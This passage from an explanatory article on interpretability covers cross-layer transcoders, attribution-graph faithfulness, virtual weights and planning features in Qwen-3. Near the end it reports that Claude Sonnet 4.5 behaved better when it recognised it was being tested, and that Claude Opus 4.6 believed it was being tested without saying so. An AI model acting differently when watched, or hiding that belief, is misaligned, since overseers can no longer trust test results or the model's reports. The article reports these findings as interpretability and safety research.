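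The two kinds of dictionary can also lead to different explanations. Gemma 2 2B completes the MIT software licence phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer graph contains features that promote forms of "sell" and others that promote present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs, which suggests that the model combines general grammar with some memorisation. In the CLT graph, the features for "sell" connect mainly to the first two layers, which suggests that the model simply memorised the text.

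Lange and colleagues found no CLT counterpart to the present-tense features. The present-tense features became active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts, which shows that they are not specific to the MIT licence. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" in that licence and had a similar effect in an invented licence. This is weaker evidence, because the features are in the last few layers and promote the verb forms directly, so suppressing them was almost certain to change the output. The researchers concede that the CLT could be right about this prompt and that the intermediate step could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

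Ameisen and colleagues described a similar case when they introduced the method. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph shows a chain of repeated Copenhagen features that activate a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce one another over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of these interactions. They write that the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful if the underlying model does work this way.

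This example also shows why the problem is hard to avoid. Merging repeated copies of a Copenhagen feature is useful, because a single missing copy in a per-layer graph can stop researchers from tracing the chain further back, but merging the step from Copenhagen to Denmark hides a computation. Lange and colleagues suggest telling the two cases apart by comparing the outputs of the earlier and later layers. If they lie in largely different directions, the earlier output is probably an intermediate result and not a copy. Researchers can then block the later layer from reading the earlier output and check whether the behaviour breaks down.

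### Replies to the charge

One reader of an online version of the paper argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unusual inputs, and asked for inputs on which the CLT and the toy network disagree, such as values other than +1 and −1. Lange agreed that the test would be interesting but called faithfulness a stronger requirement. Two programs could both multiply correctly on every input but work differently, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. In practice, the two views are closer than they sound, because setting $e$ to zero while leaving $a$ and $b$ alone gives the second layer an input that it would never receive otherwise. A perturbation is therefore itself a test on unusual inputs.

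Another reader thought that a single layer could represent this toy function faithfully, and that the licence example might just be a case where the CLT missed a feature. Lange replied that the real circuit has two steps by construction, and that the training objective makes the CLT miss such features systematically.

A third reader had tried the remedy that Lange and colleagues considered most promising, which is to penalize the sum of the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of their joint length. In CLTs for Qwen 3, this made little difference to how active features were spread across layers, possibly because of the usual tanh function in the penalty. Once tanh levels off, longer decoder vectors add almost nothing to the penalty, whichever way it measures length. Another proposal, which Lange and colleagues had not tested either, is to let features write only to the next few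 layers.

More recent CLTs show only part of the predicted pattern. In the CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained for Qwen3-8B-Base with a shared feature budget, the third layer received 13.8 active features per token even though it is easy to reconstruct. Like Lange and colleagues, they explain this by the low penalty for writing to later layers. From layer 5 to layer 27, however, the number of active features correlated at 0.85 with how hard each layer was to reconstruct. This CLT therefore did not move all of its computation to the first layers, though it may still skip individual steps.

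CLTs and per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities in the perturbation tests, which is also evidence against a large general difference between them. Per-layer transcoders had lower early error, though, which fits the idea that they copy individual steps more closely. Neither result shows how often CLTs leave out a step that matters for an explanation.

Attribution graphs do sometimes contain the intermediate steps that people expect. For "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Lindsey and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B activated features for Texas and then features that promote "Austin", alongside direct paths from Dallas to Austin. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model group the features in graphs for 100 similar prompts about capitals. Its groups included one for the intermediate step in 97 of the graphs. These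 results make it less likely that such steps usually disappear from attribution graphs, but they don't compare CLTs with per-layer transcoders.

Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives the example of a transcoder that imitates the absolute-value function but memorises an input repeated in its training data. Olah argues that such divergence is limited because each transcoder has to reproduce the true result after a single nonlinear step. By analogy, two sorting algorithms that had to match in memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. This protection is weaker for CLTs, as the Boolean network shows. There, the CLT matched the output of both layers, but its match to the second layer did not depend on its match to the first.

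Olah's proposed remedy is to train transcoders to match the MLP's Jacobian as well as its output. The added penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\big\|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{TC}}\,v\big\|_2^2$$

where $v$ is a random vector, which makes the penalty cheap to estimate. In the two-layer toy network, it would penalise the second transcoder for having a slope of 0.6 instead of 1, the cause of the wrong prediction of 1.86. In Olah's example, it removed the memorising feature but left some others slightly distorted. Olah doesn't recommend a perfect match for real models, because superposition probably adds many small effects to the Jacobian that a transcoder should ignore.

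### Comparisons with known mechanisms

Researchers can also test the method on a mechanism that others have already worked out. GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this ability to MLP neurons that promote numbers above the starting year and suppress those below it. Dunefsky and colleagues studied the same mechanism with per-layer transcoders, and Goodfire studied it with a CLT.

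Goodfire built a graph for the 1711 prompt and selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely answers. It then calculated which years each of these features promotes for about 100 starting years. Many of the features were relevant and easy to interpret. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" activates before larger years in lists of dates, including one in Roman numerals.

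The details matched the earlier account less well. That same feature promotes numbers above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would support 62 even after 90. Other features are very narrow. One contributes only for starting years between 6 and 14, and another only for 11. The original neurons responded to the starting year more systematically. Goodfire also found a feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. In ordinary text, this feature is active before a contrasting word, such as "cons" in "pros and cons".

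Lindsey and colleagues attribute the narrow features to sparse training, which favours specialised units. Part of the mismatch may also come from how the studies were compared. Goodfire selected its features with a single prompt, whereas the earlier study combined many, and Goodfire examined what each feature writes in isolation. The results show that a CLT can find relevant parts of a known mechanism without guidance, but they don't establish that its features interact as the real neurons do.

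Addition is a similar case. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs instead show lookup features, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure into many separate features, because training rewards them for preserving information but not geometry.

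Some intermediate step of this kind is unavoidable, though. If a feature reads two numbers directly, its preactivation is a sum of separate contributions from each, so

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, where the sum isn't 5. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the same limit applies to the model's own neurons. So the underlying model must also combine the two numbers in some intermediate form before it can represent their sum. This doesn't show that it uses the lookup features that the CLT found.

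## Moving from one prompt to claims about all inputs

Even a graph that passes every perturbation test describes only one prompt. To learn how a model works across inputs, researchers can compare graphs from many prompts or study the feature-to-feature connections that stay the same on every prompt. A stricter option is to accept only a replacement model that works on any input without error terms.

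Comparing graphs requires assuming that the prompts are typical and that researchers can recognise the same step when different features carry it out. Fixed connections help explain the real network only if the dictionary computes its outputs in much the same way as the network does. A free-running model requires fewer assumptions, but existing ones often make the wrong prediction.

### Looking for shared features

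The simplest way to compare graphs is to look for features that are active in all of them. By this test, Ameisen and colleagues found no general "say 'during'" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, since no feature was active on all twelve prompts that the model completes with "during".

This test is strict, because a feature active in 80 percent of the relevant contexts would be active on all twelve prompts only about 7 percent of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that Haiku has a separate mechanism for each prompt. The CLT may have split one mechanism into several features, each for a different kind of context in which "during" comes next.

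Ameisen and colleagues work around such splitting by grouping related features into supernodes by hand. Two graphs can then both contain a "say 'during'" supernode but share no features. Researchers have to judge whether the two supernodes do the same job, which makes it hard to study how far a mechanism generalises. A fixed rule for choosing features helps, because researchers can apply it to hundreds of prompts without inspecting each graph.

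### Planning in Qwen-3

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses such a rule to test whether language models choose a word in advance and fit the preceding words to it. For example, a model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" has to write "an" first. It may write "an" rather than "a" because it has already chosen "accountant".

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation of a word or concept that causes it to produce that word at some point after the next token, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also cause the model to write a context that suits the word, which they call backward planning. Being able to predict a later word from the model's activations isn't enough, since researchers could do that for a model that lists even numbers. An early "Austin" representation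 in "The capital of Texas is Austin" would count as backward planning only if it helped to produce the word "is".

They tested five Qwen-3 models on three tasks in which a later word determines the form of an earlier one. In the first, the model has to choose between "a" and "an". In the second, it has to subtract 4 dogs from 5 and write "is", not "are", before the answer 1. The third is in Spanish, with an example prompt that describes a sea animal with eight tentacles, and the model has to write "el", not "la", before "pulpo" (octopus).

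After inspecting some of the graphs by hand, they wrote a rule that picks out planning features automatically. The feature must be active on the last token of the prompt. It must also either promote the planned word (or its beginning) or have that word appear in at least five of the ten texts that activate it most. The rule doesn't test for an effect on the choice between "a" and "an", so a feature can satisfy it without having one.

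All the models usually wrote "a" where it was correct. They differed on prompts that call for "an":

| Model size | Answers on "an" prompts | Planning features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Always "a" | Seldom active |
| 4B and 8B | More often correct as size increases | Far fewer active when the model fails than when it succeeds |
| 14B | Correct more than 80 percent of the time | Many active whether or not the model succeeds |

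Hanna and Ameisen then changed the features in the real models. When a model had correctly chosen "an", setting its planning features to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had failed to choose "an", multiplying the activations of those features by five made it much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect on prompts that call for "a", because "a" is the more common article and needs less support from the planned noun. Multiplying the activations of random features did not improve the answers.

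Planning features seem to work largely through later features that promote the articles. A simpler explanation would be that the output direction of an "accountant" feature happens to resemble that of "an", but repeating the experiment with the model's other features held fixed produced much weaker effects.

This is good evidence for a claim about many prompts, because it comes from experiments on the real models across a whole dataset. The researchers used the graphs to choose which features to test. But the claim only covers a particular kind of sentence. The is/are experiments also succeeded, but the Spanish ones were less successful.

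Rhyming couplets gave a different result. The researchers gave the models 985 first lines, and the 14B model completed about 60 percent of them with a perfect rhyme. Then, at the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 percent of cases, which shows forward planning.

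To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from second lines written under the original rhyme and under a new one. A model steered towards the new rhyme completed both versions with that rhyme about equally often, so the words written under the new rhyme did not lead up to it any better than the original words did. Some features in the larger models seemed to be used to plan short phrases, such as "in the night", but they occurred in only a small minority of couplets.

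Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models have separate planning abilities for different tasks, not a single planning mechanism, so extending the a/an result to poetry would have been a mistake. Results may not carry over between models either, since earlier work found that Claude 3.5 Haiku does choose a rhyme in advance and write the line to suit it.

### How much a sample of prompts can support

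In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recommend treating explanations as statistical estimates. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to depend on the photographs, because it didn't correct for the large number of comparisons. Interpretability methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well on several tests as fully trained ones.

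Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to quantify the uncertainty of an explanation and test it against explicit alternatives. The planning study includes tests of this kind, using random features and a fixed-feature experiment.

Sample size also limits what researchers can conclude. If a mechanism appears on all of 100 randomly chosen prompts, it could still be absent from 3 percent of such prompts, since at that rate a sample of 100 would contain no exception about 5 percent of the time. A mechanism that operates on only one prompt in 10,000 would be missing from the sample 99 percent of the time. These calculations apply only to the kind of text sampled, so a hundred sentences built from one template provide little information about other sentences.

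### Virtual weights and interference

Virtual weights avoid the choice of prompts altogether. On a given prompt, one feature can influence another straight through the residual stream, through attention heads, or by way of other features. Only the first kind of path has a strength that is the same on every prompt. For a source feature $s$ in layer $\ell_s$ and a target feature $t$ in layer $\ell_t$ of a CLT, this strength is

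$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\Big)^{\top} w_t$$

The sum adds up everything that the source writes before the target reads the residual stream, and $w_t$ is the target's encoder vector.

Almost every pair of features in different layers has a virtual weight. Millions of features share a residual stream with a few thousand dimensions, so their vectors overlap even when the features are unrelated. Ameisen and colleagues call the resulting weights interference. Such a weight can be large without ever affecting the model, because the source feature is never active when the target could be.

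With so many features, we should expect some interference weights to be large by chance. If the weights between unrelated features followed a normal distribution, the largest of 10 million would be about five standard deviations above the average. A list of a feature's strongest connections can therefore consist mostly of interference. In the 18-layer model, one feature promotes the names of games, but many of its strongest connections were to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear link to games.

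Ameisen and colleagues also examined the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. Even among the strongest one in a million positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together in the sample. Some of these connections may matter on rare text outside the sample, so the result suggests interference but doesn't prove it.

### Correcting weights by co-activation

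One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues use

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

where the averages run over a large body of text. The name stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. The fraction is the source's average activation, with more weight on tokens where the target is strongly active. They weight by the target's activation because features often respond to unrelated concepts when they are only weakly active.

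Four invented sources for the same target show how the correction works:

| Source feature | Virtual weight | Average activation alongside the target | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, never active with the target | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Related, often active with the target | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Strongly active on nearly all text | 0.05 | 40 | 2.0 |
| Prevents the target from activating | −3.0 | 0 | 0 |

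The correction removes the unrelated source and keeps the related one, as intended. For the game feature, it removed connections to many unrelated concepts but kept those to another feature for game names and to one for the sport Ultimate frisbee.

As a side effect of removing interference, the correction can change which connections seem important. In the third row, a source with a tiny virtual weight gets a high corrected weight simply because it is active so often. Ameisen and colleagues observed many cases like this.

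The fourth row is a more serious problem. If one feature always succeeds in suppressing another, the two are never active together, so the correction treats a real inhibitory connection as interference. This happens in Haiku, where features for a well-known person or thing turn off "can't answer" features, which helps explain why the model answers.

Attribution graphs have the same limitation, because by default they include only active features. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the unknown "Michael Batkin". Such comparisons can reveal inhibition, but researchers need some idea of which prompts to compare.

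### Ten thousand additions

Interference is also less of a problem when researchers study only the features that matter in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition, using the prompt "calc: a+b=" with every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. These 10,000 prompts cover the domain completely, so there is no sampling error within it.

For each feature, a grid shows the activation at the equals sign, with one of the two numbers being added on each axis. A diagonal line means the feature responds to a particular sum, while a regular pattern of dots can mean it responds to the final digits. The grid completely describes when the feature is active on the addition problems it covers.

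They then kept only the virtual weights between features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts. An interactive display for the 18-layer model covers 2,931 features. These form about 4 million pairs, compared with about 50 trillion for 10 million features, so far fewer accidental connections are possible.

Most of the remaining connections made sense. Features that detect one of the two numbers connect to lookup features for combinations such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", and these connect to features for the sum. The graph for 36 + 59 shows only one route to a final digit of 5. The virtual weights also cover other sums that end in 5, and show that the feature promoting numbers that end in 5 also receives input from the lookup feature for 7 + 8.

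The complete grids also exposed mistakes in the labels. The researchers had labeled a lookup feature for 6 + 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5, based on examples in ordinary text. Similar mistakes would be much harder to find for a concept such as a harmful request, because no one can list all its possible inputs. Virtual weights still helped somewhat with this concept by showing that features for harmful requests in general receive input from features for specific kinds of harm.

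### What virtual weights leave out

Virtual weights describe the replacement model, so they don't show how well the dictionary matches the underlying model. In the two-layer toy network from earlier sections, the virtual weight from feature 1 to feature 2 is 0.4 with the good transcoders and −3 with the useless ones, but neither number shows which dictionary is better. An attribution graph for the useless transcoders would contain large error nodes, while a table of virtual weights has none.

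The global weights also don't bound the error on new inputs. A feature's true input includes a contribution from the error terms, which can be large on one prompt and small on the next. Ameisen and colleagues therefore write that global weights reveal general algorithms of the replacement model, "though not necessarily the underlying model". Researchers need additional evidence to support a claim about the underlying model. For the addition task, they could measure the influence of error nodes on all 10,000 prompts and test the main connections by intervention.

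Virtual weights also miss influence that passes through attention heads. Researchers could compute a separate weight for every head, but they would still need to know when each head attends to the relevant position. These weights would also leave out signals that pass through several heads in turn.

Another approach is to train the dictionary so that each feature has few connections. In an early experiment on Pythia-70M, a researcher trained CLTs together with SAEs for attention outputs. A learned mask set most of the virtual weights to zero, so two features were connected either on every input or on none. Because training selects connections by how much they improve reconstruction, it can keep inhibitory ones.

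In a version with about 100 connections per feature, many connections were readable, but a large share of the features had stopped activating. Reconstruction was poor even without the mask, partly because this model has no error terms, so errors accumulate from layer to layer. The model still takes its attention patterns and normalization denominators from the original model. Split features are another problem, because a feature that could depend on one "animal" feature may instead need separate connections to features for elephants, lizards and cats.

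### How complete an explanation has to be

Researchers disagree about how much of this is necessary. Ameisen and colleagues treat graphs as sources of hypotheses and judge a method by whether it produces valid ones. The argument for this standard is that a model has far too many features to test one by one, and a graph narrows the search to a few dozen. A mistaken graph does little harm if researchers then run the decisive experiment on the real model, as in the planning study. But researchers can test only the hypotheses they have, and a graph provides none about the parts of the computation in its error nodes.

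A stricter standard is that a full explanation of a model should be able to do what the model does. A free-running replacement model meets this standard only if its parts produce the right behaviour without help from the original. Anyone can test this on text that its builders never considered. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that SAEs were much further from this goal than their published scores suggested. Inserting a single SAE typically reduced a language model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. A circuit needs dictionaries in many layers, which could reduce performance further.

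Bushnaq also pointed out that a dictionary could miss half or even nine-tenths of a model's features while raising the model's loss by only a small fraction of a unit. Neel Nanda replied that he agreed with the general point but thought SAEs could still be useful. He also thought nobody yet knew how to evaluate them.

The stricter standard is still a long way off, since the best-known CLT reached only 50 percent agreement and did not replace attention. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) sets out to replace every component of GPT-2 with transcoders, including separate ones for the queries and keys that determine attention patterns. Even if a replacement model could run on its own, that would not be sufficient evidence, because it can make the right predictions by a different mechanism from the original model's.

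Two of the largest interpretability teams now prioritize work that meets neither standard. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team measures progress by objective tasks related to safety, and they recommend trying the simplest methods first.

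The main example comes from Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's misbehaviour rate had fallen to 0 percent, partly because it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, which required no replacement model, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

Anthropic's own team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly to fully understand a model's mechanisms, but now concentrates more on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor by reading their output. Another is the need to investigate incidents in which models have misbehaved.

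Some tools for this work translate activations directly into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed these cases with other methods.

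One commenter on the DeepMind post criticized the pragmatic approach, arguing that demanding a clear path to impact discourages fundamental discoveries, whose uses are hard to foresee. Nanda and colleagues do not rule out that more ambitious projects could succeed with time. Others still hope for a broad understanding of networks but doubt that it requires a trained dictionary. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons in very large models and should study them directly.

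The disagreement is mostly about what a better replacement model would be useful for. Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 improving the reconstruction and sparsity of SAEs, but later found it unclear what a lower but non-zero error meant. They had expected classifiers built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. In the perturbation tests described earlier, larger CLTs reconstructed the 18-layer model better but did not predict its responses better. Both results are evidence against using fit alone to measure understanding.

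There is less evidence on how graphs compare with simpler methods for generating hypotheses. Ameisen and colleagues' case studies can't answer this question because they concentrated on prompts where attention was not the main step. A fairer test would give several teams the same unexplained behaviours, have each use a different method, and count how many of their hypotheses passed experimental tests on the real model.

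The pragmatic approach has mostly succeeded at finding things that were present, such as a model's awareness that it was being tested. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by strength, from claims that a feature is present in the activations to claims that explain the network's computation. Finding that something is present doesn't require the strongest claims. It takes much more to show that a model never behaves in a certain way on any input. That is the best reason to keep working towards a replacement model that runs without the original model, although a replacement that disagrees with the original on half of a test set can't yet provide such assurance.
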